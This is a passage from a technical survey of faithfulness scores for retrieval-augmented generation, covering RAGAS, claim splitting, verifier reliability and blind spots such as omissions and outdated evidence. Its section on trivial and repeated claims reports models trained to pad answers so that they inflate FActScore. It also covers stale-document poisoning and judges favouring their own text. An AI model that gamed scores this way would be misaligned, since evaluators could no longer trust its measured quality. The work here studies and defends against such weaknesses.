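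Two annotators read the question and the page and decided which of the two answers was more faithful. They agreed in about 95% of cases and settled the others by discussion. An automatic method counted as correct if it gave the higher score to the answer the annotators preferred.

| Method | How it chooses | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | Higher share of supported claims | 0.95 |
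| GPT Score | ChatGPT rates each answer from 0 to 10 | 0.72 |
| GPT Ranking | ChatGPT picks the more faithful answer | 0.54 |

Asking ChatGPT to pick the better answer did little better than random choice, which would score 0.5. ChatGPT did the judging in all three methods, so the gap between RAGAS and the other two suggests that the splitting helped. Some of the gap could instead come from ties. ChatGPT sometimes gave both answers the same rating from 0 to 10, and the researchers broke these ties at random, which pulls the result toward 0.5.

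The test was also easy. ChatGPT could not have learned about the events in training, so the answer it wrote without the page was either a guess or a statement that it lacked the information. The other answer came from a passage that contained the necessary facts. Telling these two answers apart is much easier than finding one wrong date in an answer that otherwise follows its source, which is the more common problem in a working RAG system.

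*Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ispas, Simon and colleagues, 2025) shows that the task demands little. It tests K-precision, the share of an answer's words that also occur in the passage, which involves no judgment of meaning. K-precision identified the right answer 96% of the time, compared with 95% for RAGAS. Like BERTScore, K-precision would barely change if a date in the answer were altered.

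They also found that the way ties are counted can greatly change the measured accuracy. Two answers tie if they have the same share of supported claims, for example if both score 1. When Llama 3 8B acted as the verifier and had to return its verdicts in a fixed format, its accuracy was 0.72 if ties counted as failures and 1.00 if they counted as successes. For the much larger Llama 3 70B, with a simpler way of reading the verdicts, the two figures were 0.94 and 0.96.

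Es and colleagues give few details of how they calculated their accuracy of 0.95, so Ispas and colleagues assume that it is a best case. If each of 50 questions were marked either right or wrong, the accuracy would be a multiple of 0.02, so 0.95 implies half-points for ties, an average over several runs or a different number of questions. Because of sampling error, an observed accuracy near 0.95 on 50 questions is also compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 0.84 to 0.99.

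A ranking test also can't show whether a single score means anything by itself. RAGAS gets full credit for scores of 0.6 and 0.5 in the right order, just as it does for 1 and 0. K-precision put the faithful answers above 0.5, but many of the unfaithful ones landed in the middle of the scale, so the two groups overlapped. Its scores could rank two answers but were a poor guide to whether a particular answer was faithful. The larger verifiers did better. Llama 3 70B gave a score of 1 to nearly all the faithful answers and few of the unfaithful ones.

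WikiEval therefore supports only the conclusion that, in 2023, counting supported claims was a better way to use GPT-3.5 as a judge of faithfulness than prompting it for an overall judgment. Later studies compare such scores with human ratings on harder material.

### The current library

The current release of Ragas in November 2026 was version 0.4.3, according to the library's PyPI page, *Supercharge Your LLM Application Evaluations*. It was released on 13 January 2026, according to the release notes from Ragas (2026).

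The ratio hasn't changed since 2023. The Ragas documentation page *Faithfulness* illustrates it with a passage that describes Albert Einstein as German-born and gives his date of birth as 14 March 1879. The answer "Einstein was born in Germany on 20th March 1879" is split into two claims, one about the country and one about the date. The passage supports only the first, so the score is 0.5. If the first step had left the sentence whole, the score would have been 0, which shows how much the result depends on the splitting.

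The 2023 prompt for extracting statements asked only for one or more statements from each sentence. By version 0.3, the library's prompt required statements to be understandable on their own and contain no pronouns. A statement like "It opened in 1934" is difficult to check without the sentence that introduced the bridge, and a verifier could connect "it" with something else in the passage.

The second prompt is now written as an entailment task. In December 2023, lead author Shahul Es (shahules786, 2023) posted a version that describes the task as natural language inference and uses 1 or 0 instead of "yes" or "no" as the answer. Ragas' *Modifying prompts in metrics* describes the current version, in which each claim gets a written reason and then a verdict of 1 or 0.

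Developers can replace either prompt or its worked examples, and Ragas estimates that prompts suited to the subject can make scores of this kind 10–20% more accurate. The library can also translate the examples into other languages. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) applies the same ratio to Romanian and reports 96% agreement with human annotations with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

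Changing the prompt can also change what the score means. For a related score that compares an answer with a reference, the documentation suggests an instruction to accept a claim only if the text states it directly. A claim that follows from two sentences together would fail under that rule but passes under the original definition. Two teams that both report a RAGAS faithfulness of 0.9 may therefore have applied different standards of support.

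For the second step, the library can also use HHEM-2.1-Open, a small open classifier from Vectara trained to detect hallucinations. It replaces the language model's verdicts, but a language model still has to split the answer. The classifier is free and runs on an ordinary processor, which makes checking many answers cheaper. The documentation shows this option only for an older programming interface, which Ragas plans to remove in version 1.0.

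### Answers without claims

An answer such as "I don't know" contains no claims about the subject, so the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. In the GitHub thread *Getting nan(not a number) when evaluating faithfulness* (aldrinjenson, 2024), a user of version 0.1.3 asked why the library sometimes returned NaN for questions that the documents didn't cover. Es replied that this was deliberate, because a refusal isn't unfaithful and should not receive a score. The prompt included an example in which an apology produces an empty list of statements.

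Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) faced the same limit in *ragR*, which rebuilds the RAGAS scores for the programming language R. They used only questions that their documents could answer, because refusals would have tested how the scores treat abstention rather than whether the scores agree with people's judgments.

Other users in the thread received NaN for ordinary answers that did contain claims. One of them recorded the model's output and found that, after listing the statement correctly, the model had gone on to invent further questions, answers and statements until it ran out of space. The library couldn't read the result. Weaker models that don't reliably follow the required format caused the same problem. In that version, NaN could mean either a proper refusal or a technical failure.

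How a developer handles these cases affects the average score. Suppose a system refuses 20 of 100 questions and its other 80 answers average 0.9. Leaving out the refusals gives 0.90, counting them as 0 gives 0.72 and counting them as 1 gives 0.92. Leaving them out fits the definition best, but the average can mislead unless the developer also reports the number of refusals, because a system could answer three easy questions, refuse the rest and still get a perfect score.

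### How other tools define faithfulness

Several other tools calculate a faithfulness score, but they don't all use the same formula. Haystack, a framework for building applications on language models, has a *FaithfulnessEvaluator* whose method is close to that of RAGAS. It calculates the same ratio for each answer and then averages the ratios across questions, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. It also returns each claim with a score of 0 or 1, so the developer can see which claims failed.

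DeepEval's *Faithfulness* describes a different rule, under which this evaluation library counts a claim as truthful if it does not contradict the retrieved passages. A claim that the passages never mention therefore passes, and the answer about the bridge scores 3/4 = 0.75 because only the opening year fails. An optional setting, off by default, stops ambiguous claims from counting as faithful. An FAQ answer on the same page contradicts the default behavior by giving the RAGAS rule, under which a true claim that is absent from the passages counts as unfaithful.

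The developer eyanpen, in *Known Pitfall in DeepEval Faithfulness Metric*, reports a case where this mattered. A RAG system gave a detailed technical answer about mobile networks, but the search had retrieved only tables of contents. The verifier marked all 20 claims "idk", meaning that the text contained nothing to judge them by. With no contradictions, the score was

(20 − 0)/20 = 1.00

With the stricter setting, the score would have been 0. This is one user's account, but the result follows from DeepEval's definition. The less relevant the retrieved text is, the less it can contradict, so the default score can be highest when retrieval has failed completely. According to eyanpen, the stricter setting also penalizes some reasonable summaries, which the verifier marked "idk" because the passages gave the details but not the overall statement.

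DeepEval first extracts a list of facts from the passages, then compares the claims with that list. A developer can limit the list to the most important facts, but then a claim that contradicts a minor fact may go undetected.

DeepEval also has two newer modes that use a model called Jev, which returns probabilities. In the hybrid mode, a language model extracts the claims and Jev scores each one. A claim counts as truthful if its probability is above 0.65, contradictory if it is below 0.35 and borderline if it is in between. In the other mode, Jev rates the whole answer on whether every claim has support (weight 2), whether no claim contradicts the passages (weight 1) and how much of the answer is grounded (weight 1). The score is the weighted average of these ratings. The answer about the bridge gets 0 on the first two, so if Jev rates it as half grounded, its score is 0.5/4 = 0.125.

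Axion, another evaluation library, scores each contradicted claim as −1. It divides the sum of the claim scores by the number of claims and raises negative results to 0. A strict mode, intended for fields such as medicine and law, also scores claims without evidence as −1.

Datadog's *Ragas Evaluations*, the documentation of a monitoring service that offers RAGAS scores, describes the faithfulness score as the number of contradicting statements divided by the total number of statements. Taken literally, this reverses the scale, so a lower score is better. It also doesn't count claims as unfaithful if the retrieved context never mentions them.

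The table shows each rule applied to the bridge answer, which has two supported claims, one contradicted claim and one unmentioned claim. The Axion results are based on the assumptions that a supported claim counts as 1 and that, outside strict mode, an unmentioned claim counts as 0.

| Tool | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ragas, Haystack | 2/4 | 0.50 |
| DeepEval, default | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| DeepEval, ambiguous claims penalized | 2/4 | 0.50 |
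| DeepEval, Jev alone | (2 × 0 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 0.5)/4 | 0.125 |
| Axion, default | (1 + 1 − 1 + 0)/4 | 0.25 |
| Axion, strict | (1 + 1 − 1 − 1)/4 | 0 |
| Datadog's description | 1/4 | 0.25 (lower is better) |

The verdicts on the claims are the same throughout, so these differences come entirely from the formulas. A threshold chosen for one tool therefore has no fixed meaning in another.

Some tools rate the response as a whole instead of counting claims. LlamaIndex's *Faithfullness* describes a single judgment on whether the passages support the response, which doesn't show which part is unsupported. Strands Agents' *Faithfulness Evaluator* rates a response on five levels from "Not At All" to "Completely Yes". It checks the response against the preceding conversation, so a claim can pass because it agrees with something said earlier, even if no retrieved document supports it.

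## How much does the score depend on how claims are split and who judges them?

RAGAS uses a language model to split an answer into claims and to check each claim against the evidence, and the model can make mistakes in either step. The split determines how many claims there are and what each one says, and the check determines how many pass. The score can therefore change by several points, and sometimes by much more, even when the answer and the evidence stay the same.

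### Atomic facts

Many splitting methods follow *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a score for biographies written by language models. Its unit is the *atomic fact*, a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. Whole sentences were too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. An answer's score is the fraction of its atomic facts that Wikipedia supports, the same ratio as in RAGAS but with Wikipedia in place of the retrieved passages. A model's FActScore is the average over the prompts it answers.

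Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the score: nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting these assumptions. A RAG system violates the third if it retrieves old and new versions of a policy that contradict each other.

Human annotators also needed a third label, "irrelevant", partly for facts that depend on an earlier unsupported fact. For example, if Aldmoor Bridge has no railway lines, the claim that they run along its lower deck can't sensibly be judged separately. RAGAS allows only "yes" and "no", so one invented detail can lead to two claims being marked unsupported.

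### The size of a claim

Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a sentence saying that California and New York banned plastic bags. It can be split into one claim per state, but it can also be split further, into claims such as "California exists".

Suppose one sentence of the bridge answer is "Ruth Calder designed Aldmoor Bridge, which opened in 1934", but the passage gives the opening year as 1932. The last column also includes the verdicts on the answer's other two claims, about the length (supported) and the railway lines (unsupported).

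| Split | Claims and verdicts | Sentence | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Calder designed Aldmoor Bridge (yes); Aldmoor Bridge opened in 1934 (no) | 1/2 = 0.50 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Fine | Calder designed a bridge (yes); Calder designed Aldmoor Bridge (yes); Aldmoor Bridge has opened (yes); Aldmoor Bridge opened in 1934 (no) | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/6 = 0.67 |

Finer splitting can also lower the score. If the splitter divides the railway claim into "it carries a railway" and "its railway has two lines" but doesn't divide the other claims further, the answer scores 2/5 = 0.40.

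Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on real text in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*. They took the biographies that 12 language models wrote about 500 people for the FActScore study, split them into claims in seven ways, and used the same verifier each time. The table shows four of the seven methods, and its last column gives the share of claims that follow from the sentence they came from.

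| Splitter | Claims per biography | Average FActScore | GPT-4's FActScore | Claims that follow from the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical parser, with a language model to tidy the wording | 33.2 | 24.1% | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Prompt from the WiCE dataset | 20.2 | 33.0% | 54.8% | 98.1% |
| Prompt with very finely split examples | 43.5 | 33.0% | 51.1% | 96.0% |
| Original FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% | 55.9% | 97.2% |

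The six splitters that prompted a language model to write the claims gave averages within 2.3 points of one another. But scores can change in opposite directions and leave the average nearly the same. The WiCE prompt and the one that splits finely both average 33.0%, yet GPT-4 leads Alpaca 13B, a much weaker model, by 19.7 points with the WiCE prompt and by 12.2 with the other. With the parser, GPT-4 falls from first place to third, behind ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B.

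The parser did badly because it produced claims that were not in the biography, such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". A verifier rightly rejects such a claim, but the score then counts it as an error by the model that wrote the biography. Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that doesn't follow from its original sentence. This raised the parser's average from 24.1% to 27.6% and the original prompt's from 35.3% to 38.0%, so most of the gap between them remained.

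Human claim counts aren't definitive either. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT split 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims. ChatGPT produced more claims for 48 of them and fewer for 18.

### Trivial and repeated claims

A model can inflate its ratio of supported claims by stating the obvious. In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models to write biographies that were full of trivially true statements or repeated the same easy facts. They added a filter, also called Core, between the splitter and the verifier.

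| Text | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary biographies | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |

GPT-2 is very weak by 2024 standards, yet its empty biographies scored far higher than Mistral's ordinary ones. In another test, the researchers inserted false facts into good biographies and then added trivial sentences. The altered biographies could get a higher FActScore than the originals, but not when Core was used.

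Core chooses which claims to keep by solving an optimisation problem. If *xᵢ* is 1 for a claim that it keeps and 0 for one that it drops, Core maximizes

Σ *wᵢxᵢ*, subject to *xᵢ* + *xⱼ* ≤ 1 whenever claim *i* implies claim *j* or the reverse

The weight *wᵢ* is −log *P*(claim *i* | obvious facts), where the obvious facts for a biography include "this is a person". A claim that is nearly certain given those facts has a weight close to zero. In the fine split of the bridge sentence, "Calder designed Aldmoor Bridge" implies "Calder designed a bridge", so Core can keep only one of the two, and it keeps the more specific claim because that has the higher weight. It also keeps only the more specific of the two claims about the opening, which leaves two claims and returns the sentence's score to 0.50.

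Core makes the score less dependent on how the splitter divides text into claims, but a model can still dilute an error with many specific, supported facts. Jiang and colleagues also note that Core depends on the entailment models used to determine which claims imply others.

### Claims without their context

A claim extracted accurately from the answer can still mislead the verifier if it loses its context. Replacing a pronoun such as "it" with a name restores only some of that context. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a sentence in which John Smith supports government regulations during a podcast about electric vehicles. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a search could find him opposing regulation in health care, and the checker would then reject a claim that was accurate in its original context.

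They therefore test whether the missing context changes the verdict. GPT-4o rewrites each claim with as much context as possible, and the system searches for evidence and judges both versions. They ran four splitters on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Depending on the splitter and the search engine, 11.5% to 13.5% of claims received opposite verdicts with and without the context. Some of these changes came from the search returning different pages, so the share would probably be lower in RAG, where both versions are checked against the same passages.

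A correct verdict can be based on the wrong evidence. For example, a judge might mark the claim "Miller has been described as an architect" as supported because of a page about a man who designs buildings, when the original sentence was about the architect of an immigration policy.

The same study measured what the splitters left out and what they should have ignored.

| Splitter | Claims tested | Claims that follow from the answer | Checkable details covered | Sentences without a factual claim that it skipped |
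|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 2.7% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 6.5% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 97.9% |

DnD and SAFE have no instructions for sentences that contain only advice or opinion, so they extract claims from nearly all of them. Passages rarely state advice or opinions, so these claims are likely to lower a faithfulness score. VeriScore, by contrast, misses 44% of the checkable details, so the verifier can't catch errors in them.

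Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's own method, first removes content that nobody could verify, then looks for ambiguity, and then splits the sentence. If readers would probably disagree about what a sentence means, even in context, Claimify drops the whole sentence. This avoids false alarms, but it also prevents vague sentences from lowering the score.

Tools that split a response into claims now seldom misrepresent it. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 responses. Only one claim misrepresented its response, and 13 were accurate but hard to interpret without the surrounding text.

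### True claims in a misleading order

Splitting can also discard the relations between claims. Suppose a passage says that a ship struck Aldmoor Bridge and inspectors then closed it. An answer that reads "Inspectors closed the bridge. A ship then struck it" reports both events but reverses their order. If the splitter records only the events, both claims pass and the answer scores 1.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a benchmark called MontageLie from such cases. They started with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini listed the events of each summary in order, a program shuffled the list, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a new text with the events in the shuffled order. The degree of shuffling is the fraction of event pairs in the wrong order. It ranged from 0.8–0.9 in the easiest version to 0.05–0.15 in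 the hardest.

| Method | How it reads the text | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini | One atomic fact at a time | 50.5 |
| SummaC-Conv | One sentence at a time | 55.9 |
| AlignScore | One sentence at a time | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole text | 63.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole text | 64.2 |

FActScore with GPT-4o-mini did no better than guessing. The same model scored 14 points higher when it read the whole text, but it still often failed, with an AUROC of 68.8 on the easiest version and 58.6 on the hardest. DoveScore, the researchers' own method, also checks the order of events and scored over 8% higher than the other methods that split the text.

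The benchmark shows that a claim-by-claim check can miss almost all errors of this kind, but it doesn't measure how often RAG systems make them. These errors probably matter most in accounts of incidents, medical histories and legal disputes, where the order of events suggests who or what caused them.

### Splitting or judging the whole answer

The usual reason to split claims is that a verifier may accept a long claim because most of it is right. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how strong evidence for two parts of a claim can outweigh a contradiction in the third. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found the same pattern in its error analysis, in claims that the splitter had left whole.

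The measured benefit of splitting is less consistent. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting raised F1 by 0.06 on one dataset when each part of a claim had its own evidence. When all parts shared the same evidence, splitting made almost no difference on that dataset and lowered F1 by 0.07 on another. The second condition applies to RAGAS, which compares all claims with the same set of passages. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting numerical claims into yes-or-no questions lowered accuracy, mainly because some questions led the model to focus on minor points.

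Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, prompted recent models to judge the same answers in two ways, either splitting each answer into claims before giving a verdict or judging it as a whole. On common misconceptions that contradict the reference, splitting was more accurate for all four judges, but only by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant for two of them. The gain was much smaller than in the WikiEval test of 2023.

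On a dataset where half of the answers were incomplete, judging the whole answer was 7 to 16 points more accurate, because a list of an answer's claims doesn't show what is missing. A faithfulness score isn't meant to penalize omissions, so the result on misconceptions is more relevant. But all the supported answers in the test were exact copies of the reference, so Zhang's figures provide little evidence about subtle paraphrases.

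With current judges, the main benefit of splitting text into claims may be a list of the claims that failed, rather than a more accurate verdict.

### Entailment models and trained verifiers

A verifier can be a general entailment model, a small model trained for this task, or a prompted large language model. Entailment models take little compute to run, but they are trained mostly on short texts, while a RAG verifier has to find support in several long passages. The evidence for one claim may also be spread over distant sentences.

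*MiniCheck* (2024) describes a family of small verifiers built to deal with this. The researchers generated training examples in which a model has to combine sentences to reach the right verdict:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into atomic facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact only when combined.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all of these sentences. The document supports the claim.
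4. GPT-4 writes another version without one of the sentences. After a check that the fact can no longer be inferred, this version becomes an example of an unsupported claim.

A second procedure starts from real documents and deletes one sentence at a time. The training data combines about 14,000 examples from the two procedures with 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. Training treats contradicted and unmentioned claims alike, so the model's output doesn't distinguish between them.

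The model reads one document at a time and accepts a claim if any document supports it:

verdict = maxⱼ *M*(*D*ⱼ, *c*)

Here *M* is 1 if document *D*ⱼ supports claim *c* and 0 otherwise. If one retrieved passage names the designer of a bridge and another gives that designer's nationality, neither passage alone supports a claim that combines both facts. The operator would need to join the passages before running the check.

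The researchers tested the models on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark they built by combining ten datasets with human labels. It covers summaries of news and dialogue, answers from search engines, and Wikipedia sentences with their citations. Some of the labels in its AggreFact part have known flaws. The best MiniCheck model, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy at about 1/400 of the cost and beat earlier specialised models by 4 to 10 percentage points. It did this without splitting sentences into atomic facts. GPT-4 is now an old model, so this result doesn't show that small verifiers match current large ones.

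The difference in cost matters because even a short text can require many checks. A FActScore biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 facts, so comparing each with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. RAGAS gets all the verdicts on an answer from one call, but to a much larger model. Vectara's HHEM is another small verifier.

Metropolitansky and Larson tried an entailment model and GPT-4o for judging whether extracted claims followed from their source sentences. On 80 claims they had labelled themselves, the entailment model's verdicts differed from their labels on 32 claims in one configuration and 12 in another, while GPT-4o's differed on 5.

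The two kinds of verifier can also apply different standards. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, used an entailment model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check whether a system's search queries followed from its preceding reasoning. For two systems answering real search questions, the verifiers agreed on 88% and 91% of cases, with kappas of 0.75 and 0.77. Strict entailment can reject a query that is a sensible next step but doesn't follow logically from the text. Similarly, a strict verifier may reject a reasonable summary of a passage.

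### How a change of judge moves the score

A verifier makes two kinds of mistake, and they push the score in opposite directions. If *F* is the true share of supported claims, *a* is the probability that the verifier passes a supported claim, and *b* is the probability that it passes an unsupported one, the expected score is

*F* × *a* + (1 − *F*) × *b*

Suppose a strict judge passes 95% of supported claims and 20% of unsupported ones, while a lenient judge passes 99% and 40%.

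| System | True share of supported claims | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Both judges rank A above B, and both understate the difference between the two systems. But if one team scores A with the strict judge and another scores B with the lenient one, B appears better.

Rankings from a single judge are safer than absolute scores. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), which evaluates legal reasoning about human rights cases, three language models gave different absolute scores but ranked three experimental settings in the same order. Rankings can also change with the judge, though. In a pilot in November 2026, a difference between two models disappeared under a new judge.

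A judge's error rates also depend on the kind of claim. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges on pairs of texts that differed either in style alone or in one element of meaning. When the researchers set them to be equally steady, the judges scored 0.945 for ignoring changes of style but only 0.319 for responding to changes of meaning. They usually detected when a claim was broadened to cover more cases, but largely missed when one was made more certain. If a passage says that Aldmoor Bridge "may have opened in 1932" and the answer says that it did, a verifier with this weakness would pass the claim. A system that often removes such qualifications would then score too high, and its rank could change with the judge.

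### Repeated runs and prompts

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges from nine companies, using about 541,000 judgments. The judges mostly chose the better of two responses, so the study doesn't measure faithfulness directly, but it shows how much a judge's reliability depends on the test.

On MT-Bench, where the labels record human preferences, the judges' kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. On JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct, they ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth place on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench. A good result on a general test of judges is therefore weak evidence that a model will verify claims well.

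Norman and colleagues also warn that raw agreement looks much better than kappa, a gap they attribute to chance agreement. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 85% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51. Chance agreement can't explain all of this gap, because with three equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. The agreement figure also excludes comparisons that people labelled as ties, which probably accounts for much of the rest.

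A judge can give the same verdicts each time and still be inaccurate. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, almost the maximum, but it strongly favored responses in one position and had one of the lowest kappas on JudgeBench. Faithfulness scores are usually computed for one answer at a time, so position bias doesn't apply, but a verifier can still consistently accept an unsupported claim.

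Temperature strongly affects how consistent a judge's verdicts are across repeated runs. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. One changed verdict moves the score of a four-claim answer by 0.25. Random changes partly cancel out in an average over many answers, so they matter most when an operator uses the score to block or release a single answer.

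Prompt wording matters too. Zhang wrote three versions of the prompt for judging whole answers, and their accuracy with Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0.88 to 0.94 on a small sample. How the software reads the output can matter even more. Ispas and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to check answers against a reference. The correlation between its scores and human labels was 0.30 when a program searched the free text for verdicts, and 0.44 when the model had to write them in a fixed format. Larger models did better with the free text. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) includes such details in its definition of a reliable judge, along with what the software does when it can't read a verdict.

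### Judges and their own text

A judge may also favor text that it wrote itself. Norman and colleagues did not test for this, but they cite *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng. If this preference extends to verdicts on single claims, a developer who uses one model to write and verify answers will get scores that are too high. A comparison of two systems would also favor the one that shares a model with the judge. The WikiEval test couldn't reveal this bias, because ChatGPT wrote both answers in each pair.

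A judge from another developer avoids this problem, but different judges can still share the same errors. In the legal study, the three language models agreed with one another far more than the three human annotators did, and *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* concludes that the models were following a shared pattern rather than human judgment. Averaging the scores of several judges would reduce random variation, but not an error they all make.

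## What can a faithfulness score not see?

A faithfulness score doesn't measure whether the retrieved passages are correct, whether the answer leaves something out, or whether the model used the passages. It can also be low for reasons other than errors.

### Wrong or outdated evidence

An answer that accurately repeats a retrieved passage scores 1, even if the passage is false or about the wrong thing. *Automated Call for Action* (Jurkevicius and Hsu, 2026) describes the second problem in a prototype that screens pollution incidents at two Dutch coke plants. For each incident, the system retrieves permit conditions, and a language model writes a report on those that may apply. The conditions for both plants are in one collection and use similar vocabulary, so the search can return a condition that applies only to the other plant. A report that cites this condition can still count as faithful,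 because the condition is in the retrieved text.

The researchers therefore also checked whether each report cited permit conditions for the wrong plant. A rule assigned a condition to one plant if the condition's text named only that plant or its numbered emission points, and otherwise labelled it as shared. An LLM judge then flagged any report that cited a condition belonging only to the other plant, and a report counted as wrong if the judge flagged it in at least two of three runs. The table shows the results for 74 incidents, with RAGAS scores for the legal sections (checked against the permit conditions) and for the whole report (checked against all the evidence).

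| Retrieval method | Reports citing the wrong plant | Faithfulness, legal sections | Faithfulness, whole report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning and keywords | 58.1% | 0.577 | 0.816 |
| With re-ranking | 47.3% | 0.591 | 0.791 |
| With re-ranking that puts the other plant's conditions last | 0.0% | 0.653 | 0.827 |

The share of reports citing the wrong plant fell from more than half to none, while faithfulness for the whole report rose by only 0.011. Scoring the same reports a second time changed the RAGAS scores by up to 0.03, so a rise of 0.011 means little. The score for the legal sections improved more, but a value of 0.577 could not show that the reports were citing the wrong plant's permit. The re-ranking and the check used the same plant labels, so the drop to zero shows that the filter works, but not that the system finds the right conditions.

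Evidence can also be out of date. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the correct answer had changed. They counted a failure only when a model answered correctly without a document and wrongly with an outdated one. A single outdated document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. Adding an instruction to follow the document raised the rates to 66% and 75%. An operator who uses such an instruction to make answers more faithful may therefore get more outdated answers, which will score well because the document supports them. Newer models have the same weakness. An outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers.

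Ahmed and colleagues tested 50 of the cases with the same old document, changing only the date on which the model had to answer. The models rarely changed their answers to match. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases.

Always preferring the newest document doesn't solve the problem either. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) gives the example of a trial over a physician's negligence, which depends on the medical knowledge that was valid when the physician acted. An answer based on a newer source would be faithful to that source but would rely on knowledge the physician could not have had.

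### Omissions

A faithfulness score does not fall when an answer leaves out a decisive caveat. Suppose a passage says that Aldmoor Bridge has a weight limit of 40 tonnes and that lorries may not cross it in high winds. The driver of a 30-tonne lorry asks about crossing on a stormy day. An answer that gives both facts scores 2/2, and an answer that gives only the weight limit scores 1/1, so both get full marks.

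In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on clinical notes that summarize a consultation. In three published audits of AI-written notes, omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error, either a missing fact or an added or altered one. An LLM judge read the transcript and scored each note, and the researchers calculated how often the flawed note scored lower than the clean one, counting ties as half.

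A judge that checked only whether the transcript supported the note reached 0.875 on added or altered facts and 0.500, which is chance, on missing ones. Telling the judge to look for missing information as well, and averaging eight scores from 0 to 10, raised the result on missing facts only to 0.634. Missing facts are harder to detect because they leave no text in the note for the judge to check.

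Reversing the comparison works better. The checker first lists the facts in the source, then looks for each one in the answer:

coverage = source facts found in the answer / all source facts

A simple version of this check reached 0.817 on omissions. But it flagged 98.7% of the clean notes, because it listed about 62 facts per consultation and no real note contains them all. A more selective version, which removed weak facts and graded the rest by severity, detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. A single prompt using the same procedure detected 36.9% and flagged 6.2%. Both versions missed most of the notes with omissions. In RAG, the checker would also have to decide which facts matter for the question, since a good answer leaves out most of what the search returns.

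### True additions, arithmetic and advice

Claims that the passages don't support may still be true or useful. Valjakka and colleagues measured how often faithfulness labels mark such additions as errors when the aim is to find factual mistakes. In one test, 52.9% of factually correct answers were labeled as hallucinations. The share fell to 23.2% after the researchers removed the extra material from the answers.

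*FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark for summaries, has a separate "benign" label for content that the source doesn't support but that world knowledge, common sense or logic does, and that a reader would accept or welcome. The RAGAS ratio has no such category, so a helpful explanation that goes beyond the source lowers the score as much as a made-up claim does.

A verifier may reject a claim that requires arithmetic, even though the RAGAS definition accepts claims that can be inferred from the passage. If a passage gives tuition as £18,000 a year, a reader can infer that two years cost £36,000, but the verifier may reject that total because the passage never states it. Advice such as "check with the university" also fails if the step that splits the answer into claims treats it as one.

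### Support by coincidence

A model can answer from memory and happen to agree with a passage. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that already knows Berlin is the capital of Germany. It writes the answer, then cites a document that says the same thing. They call this *post-rationalization*. Under their definition, a citation is faithful only if three conditions hold:

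- The cited document is among those the system retrieved.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document had a causal effect on the statement.

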